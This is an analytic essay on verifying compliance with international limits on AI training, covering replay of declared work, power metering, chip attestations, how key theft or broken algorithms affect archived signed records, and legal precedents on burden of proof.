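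A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but not that the Prover did that work. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the model with finished values hidden in the data. To catch such tricks, the Verifier can require a random starting point and a random order of training data, and test whether the model has memorized its most recent training data. But Baker and colleagues describe these defenses as heuristic and accept that someone may find a way around them. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training.

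Even honest re-runs may not match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by replay, attributes small differences to the hardware, the low-level software and the order in which a chip adds numbers. Recent work suggests that engineers can remove these differences. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 tested steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) down to the last bit. Training this way took about 9 to 13 percent longer. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and no one has yet shown that the method works for a training run across thousands of chips.

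An exact match may also require the Verifier to use the same type of chip as the Prover, and a backdoor in that type would then affect both runs. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on a chip that the Verifier trusts, which would give an approximate comparison. Imitating the Prover's chip in software would give a more exact one, but one expert told them it could take about 10,000 times as much computing.

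### Metering power

Re-running covers only the work the Prover declares. To look for undeclared work, the Verifier can measure how much electricity the chips use and check whether the declared work accounts for it. But power is a poor guide to computation. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its computing capacity, depending on the task and the software.

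Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power record cannot exclude, as a fraction of declared capacity. Their measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16, so the record could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. A Prover that adjusted its work to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity. With every restriction they considered, including a Verifier that can re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059, equivalent to 590 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

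The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. Training repeats the same step, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility that secretly replaces the serving of finished models with training, and looks for this rhythm at the power meter. However, filtering out fluctuations near that frequency would remove the signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures closer to the chip, recording the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, including during training hidden within declared serving.

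Meters outside the site are much less useful. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, a steady load of 10 megawatts does not identify an AI facility, and an operator can hide its consumption by generating its own power. Inspectors would have to install meters inside and look for hidden cables and generators. The rate of false alarms when detecting training from power use is also uncertain. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that had measured it.

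### Combining an attestation with a sensor

Suppose a cheating Prover can forge an attestation with probability 0.5 and escape an independent sensor with probability 0.2. A compliant Prover passes the attestation check with probability 0.99 and the sensor check with probability 0.95. If the checks are independent, the likelihood ratio for passing both is

(0.99 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9405 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 9.4

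With a 10 percent initial chance of cheating, the odds of compliance rise from 9:1 to about 85:1, and the chance of cheating falls to about 1.2 percent.

| Evidence | Cheat passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| Sensor alone | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.3% |
| Both, independent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 1.2% |
| Both, where half of successful forgers also control the sensor | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.4% |
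| Both, where every successful forger also controls the sensor | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6% |

In this example the sensor is the stronger evidence, and the attestation roughly halves the remaining doubt. The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and the true value would depend on the size of the violation. A power meter would almost always miss hidden work that used 1 percent of a cluster.

If the attestation is valid but the sensor raises an alarm, the chance of cheating is about 47 percent, which is enough to justify an inspection but not an accusation. A compliant Prover would fail at least one of the two checks about 6 percent of the time, so the parties would need to agree on how to follow up alarms.

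The last two rows of the table cover checks that share a component, such as a sensor that signs its readings with the same type of chip that signs the attestations. A Prover that can extract one key can probably extract the other and forge the sensor's readings. In the fourth row, half of the Provers that can forge attestations can also forge readings. The chance of passing both checks is then 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.3, and most of the benefit disappears. If all of them can forge readings, the two checks together are slightly worse than the attestation alone, because the sensor no longer catches any forger but still raises false alarms about honest Provers.

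Such overlaps are easy to miss. For video inspections, Avellar and Grunewald suggest an off-the-shelf camera that contains a TPM and digital certificates, but ROCA and TPM-FAIL exposed keys in widely sold TPMs. Cankaya and colleagues refer to proposals for re-running the work under confidential computing. This could bring back the weaknesses of server processors unless the Verifier keeps those machines out of the Prover's reach. Methods can also depend on one another. Kimpson and colleagues reached their best figure for power metering only by assuming that the Verifier could re-run the declared work, so a Prover that defeated the re-runs would also weaken the power evidence. A Verifier should therefore not multiply the ratios for those two checks as if they were independent.

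## Whether a stolen key discredits earlier records

Suppose an alarm leads to an inspection, and the inspectors establish that the Prover has extracted a chip's attestation key. The Verifier will reject anything the chip signs from then on, but it must also decide which of the chip's older attestations in its archive still count as evidence.

The signatures cannot settle this, because a signature does not show when someone made it. Anyone who has the key can sign a record in October and date it January, and it will pass the same mathematical check as one signed in January. The Verifier's nonce does not prevent backdating, because the Prover has known January's nonce since January. It does prevent anyone from signing September's record in advance, because nobody can predict September's nonce.

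The Verifier therefore needs evidence of the date from outside the signature, and a rule about which dates matter.

### Three validity rules

*How to avoid the Breakdown of Public Key Infrastructures* (Braun, Hülsing and colleagues, 2013) compares three rules for deciding whether a signature is still valid after something has gone wrong in the chain of certificates above it. The rules differ in when each certificate must be unexpired and unrevoked.

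- Under the shell rule, every certificate in the chain must be good when someone checks the signature. In the most common version, the date of signing plays no part.
- Under the extended shell rule, every certificate must have been good when the signer signed.
- Under the chain rule, the signer's own certificate must have been good at signing. Each higher certificate need only have been good when its key signed the certificate below it.

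Suppose a manufacturer uses its intermediate key to certify a chip in January, then revokes the intermediate certificate on 1 June. The chip signs one record in March and another in July, and the Verifier checks both in August. Under the shell rule, both records fail. Under the extended shell rule, the March record passes and the July one fails. Under the chain rule, both pass because the intermediate certificate was valid when the manufacturer certified the chip. If the manufacturer had revoked the chip's certificate instead, the March record would pass and the July one would fail under both the extended shell rule and the chain rule.

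Most software used the shell rule when Braun and colleagues wrote. The rule works well for website visits, where signing and checking happen almost together, but poorly for archives, because a record becomes invalid as soon as any certificate above it expires, even if nobody attacks anything. AMD's certificates for individual chips last seven years. Germany required the chain rule for qualified electronic signatures, which have special legal standing.

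The 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a certificate authority, illustrates the harm of rejecting everything. The attack produced a fake certificate for Google, and Braun and colleagues list it among several cases that made it necessary to revoke an authority's certificates. Under the shell rule, such a revocation also invalidates every certificate that depends on the authority. Customers who did nothing wrong can no longer prove their identity or sign anything until they get new certificates, and the signatures they made before the break-in become invalid too. The rule rejects all signatures because, if nobody can tell genuine ones from forged ones, that is the only way to be sure of rejecting the forgeries.

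The damage could be larger in an AI agreement. A single Intel intermediate authority covers every multi-package server, so under the shell rule the theft of its key would invalidate the attestations of all such machines, in every country, including those of Provers who had complied. A Prover whose archive contained an incriminating record could also exploit the rule by leaking its own key and waiting for Intel to revoke the certificate, which would invalidate the record.

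### Nine monthly records

An example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. A chip signs a record on the last day of each month from January to September. Inspectors keep the machine under seals and cameras only until the end of March. The Verifier receives the hashes of the January to June records as the chip makes them, but no hashes after that. On 1 October the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen the chip's key and revokes it. The Prover then hands over all nine records in full.

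| Test for keeping a record | January to March | April to June | July to September | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell rule | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |
| The record's own date is before the revocation | Keep | Keep | Keep | 9 |
| Proof of existence before the revocation | Keep | Keep | Reject | 6 |
| Proof of existence before the earliest possible theft | Keep | Reject | Reject | 3 |

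The second test is worthless because a forger can write any date into a record. For this chip, the extended shell and chain rules amount to the third test once the Verifier requires independent evidence of the signing date. Ansper, Buldas and colleagues (2001) explicitly adopt the third test in *Efficient Long-Term Validation of Digital Signatures*, counting a signature as valid if someone can prove that it existed before the revocation.

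That is a sensible test for contracts, because the owner of a stolen key normally wants to revoke it quickly. A Prover that has extracted its own key will keep quiet, and the revocation date then shows only when the manufacturer found out. Write P for the date by which independent evidence shows that a record existed, and C for the cut-off. The Verifier keeps a record if

P < C

The third test sets C at 1 October. The last test sets it at 1 April, the first day someone could have opened the machine unobserved. The theft happened between those dates, and the Verifier may never learn when.

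If the Verifier had received all nine hashes on time, the third test would keep nine records, but the last test would still keep only three. The last test's cut-off can move only if the machine is supervised for longer.

The April, May and June records still have some value as evidence, because the Prover committed to their contents before it knew what the Verifier would learn over the summer. If a power meter or a witness later contradicts the May record, the Prover cannot produce a revised version that matches the hash. But it could have written the July, August and September records in a single afternoon in October, with all the other evidence available.

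A Verifier might prefer degrees of doubt to a sharp cut-off. If the theft was equally likely to have happened on the first day of any month from April to September, the chance that it came before the April record is one in six, before the May record one in three, and before the June record one in two. These figures assume that the date was random, but a Prover that planned to cheat would probably take the key as soon as it could, in which case all three records deserve the same suspicion.

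Three is also the best case, which applies only if the thief had to open the machine. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors needed only software and administrator rights, so seals and cameras would not have ruled it out in January, and the Verifier might have to reject all nine records. It might also have to reject all nine if the processor was second-hand and a previous owner could have extracted its secrets. However, if a reset replaces the keys on that hardware, inspectors who returned on 1 July, examined the server and had it create new keys could start a new series of reliable records.

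### Proof of existence

To date a signature, the signer usually sends a hash of the signed record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. Estonia relied on such time-stamps when it kept accepting old signatures from its weak identity cards. The record must have been made after the Verifier issued its nonce and before the authority issued the time-stamp.

But a time-stamp is itself a signed statement, with its own key and chain of certificates. If someone steals the authority's key, its time-stamps no longer prove that records existed at the stated times. Braun and colleagues therefore say that time-stamps only defer the problem. The authority must also report the time honestly and be reachable whenever someone signs, and anyone who later checks a record must also check its time-stamp.

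If the Prover sends each hash to the Verifier, the Verifier knows from its own files when the hash arrived and need not trust an outside authority. The Prover should get a signed receipt, since a hostile Verifier could otherwise deny receiving the hash. A state outside the agreement would still have to believe one side or the other, so the Prover might send the hash to several governments or publish it. Braun and colleagues mention newspapers and official gazettes as ways to establish a date, but doubt that this is convenient or that printed copies will survive well over the long term.

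#### One hash for a whole fleet

A Prover with thousands of chips does not have to publish thousands of hashes. It can combine them in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each value is the hash of the two below it. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

d₁ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), d₂ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), d = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)

The Prover publishes only d. To show later that the second record was in the tree, it hands over the record together with h₁ and d₂. The Verifier hashes the record to get h₂, computes H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ d₂), and compares the result with d. Nobody can add a record afterwards without changing d.

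The proof grows slowly with the number of records, and for 10,000 records it contains 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. Ansper and colleagues used such trees to reduce the computation done by an electronic notary, which confirms that a certificate was valid when the notary received a signature. The notary collects the requests that arrive within a minute, builds a tree from them and signs only the top hash. If signing takes 10,000 times as long as hashing and 1,000 requests arrive in each round, the notary works about 900 times faster than it would by signing each answer separately.

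Publishing a single value each month would therefore be enough to date the records of an entire fleet. It would also stop the Prover from adding records to an earlier month, but it would not reveal any that the Prover had left out from the beginning.

#### Certificates for a single document

*One-Time Certificates for Reliable and Secure Document Signing* (Mayr, Zambonin and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which the signer creates a new key pair for every document and the certificate authority puts the document's hash into the certificate. A thief who later gets the key can still sign other documents with it, but those signatures fail verification because the certificate covers only the original document. Mayr and colleagues argue that because the signer deletes the key after use, nobody needs to revoke the certificates or time-stamp the signatures.

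If the Verifier or a neutral body ran the authority, every certificate would also serve as a proof of existence, since the authority must have received the hash before issuing it. The authority would have to respond each time a chip signed, and everyone would have to trust it not to backdate its certificates. It would also certify any hash it received, so a Prover that controls the signing chip could get a false record certified.

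### Forward-secure signatures

All these methods need someone outside the machine to receive something when a record is made. A forward-secure signature scheme is meant to remove that need by erasing old signing keys.

The scheme divides a key's life into T periods. The public key stays the same throughout, but each period has its own secret key, sk₁ to sk_T, and every signature includes its period number. At the end of each period, the device computes the next secret key from the current one, which it then deletes. In a simple construction, the secrets form a chain in which s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂) and so on. A thief who breaks in during period 4 gets s₄ and can compute s₅, but cannot reverse the hash function to recover s₃.

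AMD's versioned keys form a chain in the opposite direction, so a thief who captures the current secret can forge the past.

With a forward-secure scheme, the issuer can revoke a key for only part of its life. The checking service then accepts signatures from periods before the theft and rejects those from the period of the theft onward. Suppose the chip in the example had used monthly periods, and an outsider stole its key in April. The issuer would revoke periods 4 to 9, and the first three records would remain valid even if nobody had kept any hashes.

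Braun and colleagues recommend a scheme called XMSS, in which every signature has its own period. They describe it as about as fast as today's common signatures. The quantum computers that would break those signatures should not break XMSS, because it relies only on hash functions.

#### When the signer is the suspect

These guarantees depend on the device deleting its old keys. An honest company wants them deleted because that protects it from thieves, but a Prover that intends to forge its own records wants to keep them. If the Prover copies s₁ before the chip deletes it, the Prover can compute the secret for every later period and sign a record for any month.

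The Prover may not even need to be quick. If the chip derives s₁ from its root secret, deleting s₁ achieves little, because someone who extracts the root secret in September can recompute January's key. To prevent this, the chip would have to generate s₁ from fresh random numbers with inspectors present, and the inspectors would have to watch the machine until the keys they cared about were gone. In the example, this again protects three records. Forward security would save the Verifier the small effort of collecting hashes, but it would not lengthen the period for which the records are reliable.

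No method of dating records helps, either, if the Prover signed falsely from the start. With an attack like BadRAM, a genuine chip signs a false measurement with the right key at the claimed time, so proving exactly when the record was created doesn't show the Verifier that the measurement is true.

Braun and colleagues note that ordinary signers may want to falsify the dates in their own signatures, but say that their work does not consider this problem. In a footnote, they suggest that publicly announcing which period numbers belong to which day would help somewhat. An announcement would catch a signer who had kept only the current key, but not one who had kept s₁.

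They also rely on the certificate holder to determine when the theft happened. The holder could record the latest period number each day in memory that nobody can overwrite, or publish it in a newspaper. This is reasonable advice for a certificate authority that has suffered a break-in, but in an AI agreement the holder would be the suspect and could choose the date of its own offense.

Published period numbers could still be useful to a Verifier, because an honest XMSS device never uses a number twice. If two different records have the same number, somebody must have kept or recovered an old key. A careful forger would suppress the original record to avoid detection, so the Verifier would need its own copy of that record, or at least its hash.

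### Keys that nobody had to steal

There may be no date of theft to find, because some keys are weak from the day the device creates them and sometimes the signature algorithm itself fails.

| | Stolen key | Key weak from the start | Broken algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a forger needs | Access to the chip, or to a copy of its secrets | The public key and knowledge of the flaw | The public key and the method |
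| Earliest possible forgery | The first unsupervised access | The day the public key became available | The day somebody first had a practical method |
| Records in doubt | Those of one chip | Those of every device with the faulty key generator | Everything signed with the algorithm at that key size |

In October 2026 researchers found that eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had private keys that were far too small. According to Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, the keys had between 3 and 8 random bits, while a normal key of this type has about 384. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight, and one of them was the number 4. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a less extreme weakness in hundreds of RSA keys in real use. These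 keys had so many zeros among their bits that anyone who noticed the pattern could quickly compute the private key.

Such a key has no meaningful theft date, because an outsider could have calculated it as soon as the public key was available. The cut-off therefore falls before the first signature, and the Verifier keeps none of the nine records. The Verifier can at least test public keys for known faults before it enters a chip in its register. That test would have missed Infineon's faulty keys for years, until someone published the pattern to look for.

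Intel's server memory encryption has also been weak since manufacture, but it belongs in the first column because the weakness only makes it possible to steal a key, and a forger still has to attack each machine. The relevant date is therefore still when someone first had unsupervised access to the machine.

#### A broken algorithm

Better methods and faster computers gradually make it possible to factor the public numbers in larger RSA keys. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored an 896-bit challenge number on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) notes that this was the second record in 16 days and that the computation ran on idle graphics processors. No device used the number as a key. Ivezic considers 2048-bit RSA, the larger of the two sizes in the Infineon case, still out of reach of ordinary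 computers.

Because the records fall in order of size, the Verifier can use the public history to estimate roughly when keys of a given size became breakable. A signature with a 2048-bit key and a proof of existence from 2026 would predate any publicly known ability to forge it by factoring. But the public history can lag behind what is possible. Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, describes how researchers forged signatures for 1024-bit RSA without recovering the private key. The computation took 1,380 processor-core years and worked only on signatures without the usual formatting, so it does not threaten normal use. But the method dates from 2007, so a Verifier could argue for a cut-off anywhere between 2007 and 2026 for signatures of that kind.

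More serious problems came to light in early December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They said the weaknesses had always existed but were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

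Neither document names the broken algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might remain usable for a while. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. Schneier did not know the details but thought it very unlikely that the break exposes systems in use.

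This matters for attestation because Intel's quotes and certificates use P-256, while AMD's and NVIDIA's chips sign with P-384. If Valsorda is right and the method becomes practical, anyone who had it could compute an Intel machine's certified key from the public certificate. Seals on the server would not prevent this. The Verifier could forge the Prover's records too, as with the Infineon keys.

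The Verifier also cannot work out a cut-off from what the companies have published. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Withholding the method is prudent, but it means nobody outside the companies can tell when forgery first became possible, so an older proof of existence is safer than a newer one.

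A plain hash has an advantage over a time-stamp here. A time-stamp signed with a broken algorithm does not prove a record's date, because a forger can make one with any date. A hash that reached the Verifier in March, or appeared in a newspaper, still shows that the record existed by then, as long as the hash function is sound. A Verifier with an archive signed on P-256 could put all of it into one Merkle tree and publish the root hash. This would protect the archive against later forgeries, but would not detect records already forged.

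The chips themselves are harder to repair. NSA warns that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust, the fixed components on which the rest of a device's security depends, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some registered chips might therefore keep signing with the old algorithm until their owners replaced them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that each scheme can be replaced. Putting two signatures of different kinds on each record would guard against the failure of one algorithm, but it would give little protection against a Prover that can read both keys out of the same chip.

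### Who has to prove the date of theft

In most disputes the evidence will not show when the Prover took the key, or even whether it had done so before a certain month. The outcome then depends on which side has to prove the date. Courts face the same problem when a measuring instrument turns out to be faulty.

Ansper and colleagues give a commercial example in which Alice borrows $100 from Bob and signs a promissory note. If she is liable for everything her device ever signs, she bears the cost of any theft, even though no signing device is completely safe. If Bob has to prove that the device was secure, nobody will want to rely on digital signatures. Ansper and colleagues conclude that the parties need reasonable rules known to everyone in advance, but they leave the liability rules to others.

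Unlike Alice, who would like to escape her signature while Bob wants it to hold, a Prover usually wants its records of compliance to hold, and the Verifier doubts them. The signer is then the suspected forger, so a rule that protects the signer from a thief would protect the party under suspicion.

There is a strong case for placing the burden of dating the theft on the Prover. It has the machines, the maintenance logs and the staff, and it can easily send a hash or admit an inspector. The Verifier has almost no way to date a theft inside a building it cannot enter, since many of the known attacks leave no trace. If the Verifier had to prove the date, it would nearly always fail, and a Prover would gain by destroying its logs.

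The objection is that an honest Prover cannot prove that nothing happened. It might have complied for three years and then have all its records discarded because a university published an attack on its processors. Others, such as the manufacturer or a government with power over it, could also have had the key. The Verifier could also abuse the rule by keeping quiet about a flaw while favorable records accumulated, then announcing it when it wanted to discard them. If the agreement were between the United States and China and the chips came from Intel, an American company would decide when to revoke keys.

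I would not be fair to make either side prove a date that neither can know.

It is easier to establish when the machine was last known to be intact, because inspectors can record that as they go. The parties could agree beforehand to set the cut-off at the end of the last supervised period, which is 1 April in the example. The Prover could move the cut-off to a later date with evidence outside its own control, such as footage from the inspectors' cameras. The Verifier could move it to an earlier date by showing that a known attack would have worked on that model despite the seals.

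This rule puts most of the burden on the Prover, which seems right because the Prover controls the evidence, but it also limits what the Prover has to show. The rule would be tolerable only if losing a record did not count as a violation. In the example, because six records were rejected, the Prover would have to support its account in some other way, such as by letting the Verifier re-run part of the declared training.

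A Prover confronted with a signed record of forbidden training may claim that someone stole its key and forged the record. If the Prover reported the theft before the dispute began, the claim should be considered. If it mentions the theft only afterwards, the Verifier can reasonably ask for proof, since otherwise any Prover could disown any record. But if the Verifier could have forged the record itself, because the key was weak or the algorithm was broken, the Verifier would have to show that the record's hash came from the Prover at the time. The best evidence would be a receipt signed by both sides with an algorithm that is still secure.

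## How tribunals have treated records from compromised instruments

In 2018 two tribunals decided how much weight to give old records after a trusted safeguard had failed. New Jersey's highest court excluded breath-test results even though there was no evidence that any particular result was wrong. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals in sports disputes, required evidence about each athlete, even though people working for a state-run scheme had opened sample bottles sold as tamper-evident. The decisions differ mainly because the party with the burden of proof used the records for a different purpose in each case.

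### The skipped thermometer check

New Jersey police measured drivers' blood alcohol with the Alcotest, a machine made by Draeger. Every six months, a police coordinator recalibrated each machine using solutions of known alcohol content heated to 34°C, about the temperature of human breath. The coordinator first had to confirm with a separate thermometer that the solutions were within 0.2 degrees of that temperature. The thermometer's readings had to be traceable to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), meaning that an unbroken series of comparisons, each with a known margin of error, connected them to the national standard. Afterwards, the coordinator signed a certificate stating that he had followed every step.

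In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator, Sergeant Marc Dennis, with skipping the thermometer check on three Alcotest machines and signing the certificates anyway. Machines he had calibrated over several years had tested 20,667 people. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty to drunk driving 11 days before Dennis was charged, solely because of an Alcotest reading, and she asked to withdraw her plea. The machine that tested her was not one of the three, but the State accepted that nobody could confirm whether Dennis had used the thermometer on it.

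In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered whether skipping the check undermined or called into question the scientific reliability of later breath tests. The court asked a retired judge, Joseph Lisa, to hear the experts and report. The State had the burden of proof because it offered the results as evidence. Lisa asked whether it had shown by clear and convincing evidence that the tests were reliable without the check, a standard that requires a firm belief in the claim. The court applied New Jersey's rule for scientific evidence in criminal trials, under which the party offering a technique must clearly establish that the relevant scientists generally accept it as reliable. The technique need not be infallible. The State met neither standard.

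An expert testified that an error of one degree would change the results by 7 percent, so a driver with a true reading of 0.075 percent could get 0.082, over the legal limit of 0.08. The State answered that the machine used two other temperature probes, and that ten things would have to go wrong together for an error to pass unnoticed. Lisa found that three small faults would be enough. Draeger had made and calibrated both probes as well as the heating units, so one mistake in its laboratory could affect all of them, and the separate thermometer was the only independent check. Thousands of attestations from one chip model are similarly weak evidence, because one flaw in that model could affect them all.

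Lisa thought an undetected error in any one calibration was "reasonably plausible", though not likely. But the state carried out about 1,200 calibrations a year, and he concluded that some errors would go unnoticed if coordinators skipped the check. The state had not measured how much less reliable the machines were without the check. Lisa also took into account that a reading alone could be enough to convict a driver, and that a defendant cannot cross-examine a machine.

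#### What happened to past convictions

The court excluded results from machines calibrated without the thermometer and vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had died by then. It left the other convictions in place, but ordered the State to notify everyone affected and allowed people whose cases were over to apply for relief. Because the State had waited about a year to notify them, the court relaxed the usual five-year deadline.

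An order of the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019) reported that more than 13,000 of the cases had ended in a finding of guilt, and it put another retired judge, Robert Fall, in charge of them. Six months later the court assigned three more retired judges to help him (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 2019). A successful application removed only the reading from the evidence. Kim Otis, a defense lawyer quoted in WHYY's *20,000 DWI cases cast in doubt by N.J. Supreme Court ruling*, pointed out that the State could still convict a driver on what the police had observed.

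It took years to establish whose results were in doubt. When a court convicted Thomas Zingis of drunk driving in December 2018, prosecutors sought a heavier sentence because of an earlier conviction in 2012. Zingis argued that they had not shown the earlier result to be free of Dennis's work. The prosecutors replied that Dennis had not affected the county in question and that Zingis had never received a notice. But in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted a finding that the State's notices had missed some of the people affected, so the lack of a notice was weak evidence that Dennis's work had not affected Zingis's result.

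A spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests provided better evidence because it gave the machine's serial number and latest calibration date for each test. Comparing it with the files on Dennis's calibrations showed that he had not calibrated the machine used on Zingis in 2012. The court ordered prosecutors to make this comparison whenever they relied on a conviction from the affected years, and to publish the spreadsheet without names and other identifying details. A Verifier sorting an archive after a break would need similar data on which chip signed each record and when inspectors had last examined that chip.

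Massachusetts went further after misconduct at the state office responsible for breath tests. Hundreds of drivers challenged a newer Alcotest model, and thousands more cases waited for the outcome, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded nearly eight years of results from pending prosecutions. Defendants seeking to withdraw guilty pleas no longer had to prove serious government misconduct, but each still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it.

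### The opened bottles of Sochi

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratories relied on sealed bottles to protect athletes' urine samples from tampering. The International Olympic Committee later concluded that the organizers of a Russian doping scheme had opened bottles and replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had supplied in advance. It banned athletes from the Olympics for life and annulled their results, and 39 Russian athletes appealed.

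LawInSport's *CAS delivers two reasoned awards in the matter of 39 Russian athletes* reports that the CAS panels unanimously found that the IOC's evidence did not have the same weight in every case. For 27 athletes, it was not enough to establish a violation, so the panels annulled their sanctions and restored their results. For the other 12, it established that someone had manipulated their samples and that they had violated the rules. The panels upheld the decisions against them but replaced their life bans with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games.

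The IOC had accused individual athletes, so proof of the scheme did not settle their appeals. The organizers could have put an athlete on a list without giving that athlete drugs, or planned to swap a sample and never done it. The scheme made every Russian sample from Sochi suspect, but its existence did not show which athletes had taken part.

In the CAS case *Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee*, the IOC's evidence included scratch marks on the bottles, the salt content of the urine, DNA analysis, and testimony from Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory. It also used the "Duchess List" of athletes who were supposed to receive a steroid mixture Rodchenkov had developed.

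Evidence of added salt explains why Zubkov lost on the main point while the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov won. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2018), the IOC treated added salt as key evidence of tampering because someone swapping urine could use it to bring the replacement sample's density closer to the value recorded when the athlete gave the original. Two sets of experts had assessed the salt in Zubkov's sample, and their findings counted against him. The panel had no comparable evidence against Legkov, who got back a gold and a silver medal.

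DNA analysis showed that the urine in both men's bottles was their own. This did not rule out a swap, because an athlete could have supplied clean urine months earlier. Similarly, an attestation signature does not show when it was made.

Marks on an athlete's own bottles were not always enough to uphold a doping sanction, because CAS still had to decide what the athlete had done. Three biathletes who later appealed were all on the Duchess List, and investigators had found scratches indicating that someone had opened each athlete's bottles. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2020) reports that CAS was still reluctant to uphold sanctions on evidence that the athletes might have doped.

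### When a compromised instrument is enough

Proof that an instrument was unreliable can be enough to exclude its records, but it does not prove that the person or state they concern broke a rule. New Jersey wanted to use breath tests to convict drivers, so doubt about the machines weakened the state's case. The IOC wanted to use the tampering as proof of guilt, so it had to connect the tampering to each athlete. After the scheme came to light, a clean test from Sochi was poor evidence that an athlete had been clean, but it did not prove that the athlete had cheated.

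Even in New Jersey, general doubt about the Alcotest was not enough to put a result in question. The records had to show that Dennis had calibrated the machine used before the test, but the driver did not have to show that the reading was wrong.

Applied to an AI agreement, the two decisions suggest the following division.

| Claim | Who would have to prove it | Effect of a known break in the chip model |
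|---|---|---|
| The Prover's attestations show that it complied | Prover | Excludes them, unless the Prover shows that another safeguard protected the chips |
| A signed record shows that the Prover ran forbidden training | Verifier | Excludes it, unless the Verifier has separate evidence that it is genuine |
| The Prover forged attestations | Verifier | Not enough without evidence of tampering |
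| A particular company took part in the forgery | Verifier | Not enough without evidence about that company |

The New Jersey decision applies only partly to an agreement between states. Its strict standard protects people from wrongful conviction, and such an agreement has no criminal defendant. An arbitration panel might admit a doubtful attestation but give it little weight. However, the State of New Jersey owned the machines, employed the coordinator and kept the calibration records. A Prover that offers its own attestations as proof is in a similar position, so it is reasonable to expect it to show that its instrument worked.

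That would be difficult with current server processors. A Prover would have to show that specialists generally accept the processors' attestations as reliable even when the owner is the suspected attacker, but Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. The Prover would need an equivalent of the separate thermometer, such as seals and cameras that the inspectors control.

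The Sochi decisions apply less directly to a government. The athletes did not run the laboratory, and requiring evidence about each of them protected any who had no part in the scheme. A government that organized the forgery of attestations would be in the position of the scheme's organizers. If the Verifier proved that such a program existed, it would have a strong case against the government without identifying every false record. It would still need individual evidence to justify sanctions against a particular company or to decide which of its records to discard.

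### Evidence under one state's control

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), before the International Court of Justice, Britain faced a problem much like the Verifier's. Its warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and it argued that Albania had colluded with another state to lay them. The Court rejected this argument because the evidence did not reach the degree of certainty required for so grave a charge. It never established where the mines came from.

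Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice said that the presence of mines in a state's waters does not in itself make that state responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory may make direct proof impossible, so the victim must have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence." *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note, includes a fuller extract, which shows that exclusive control affects the methods of proof. Britain still had to prove its case but could do so indirectly, and the Court held Albania responsible.

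Under this approach, if inspectors found a memory interposer in one of the Prover's servers, the discovery would not prove that the government had forged attestations, because a dishonest employee might have installed the device. The Verifier could add that maintenance logs were missing for that week, that the power readings did not match the declared work, and that guards had turned inspectors away. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but together they could support an inference that the government knew about the device. Proving that the government had ordered the forgery would be harder, as Britain found when it tried to prove collusion.

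The argument is strongest when only the Prover could have produced the false record. For attacks on server memory, a Prover that guards its own data center has nearly exclusive control. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, or the key was weak enough for the Verifier to compute, control of the building would be much weaker evidence of who forged the record.

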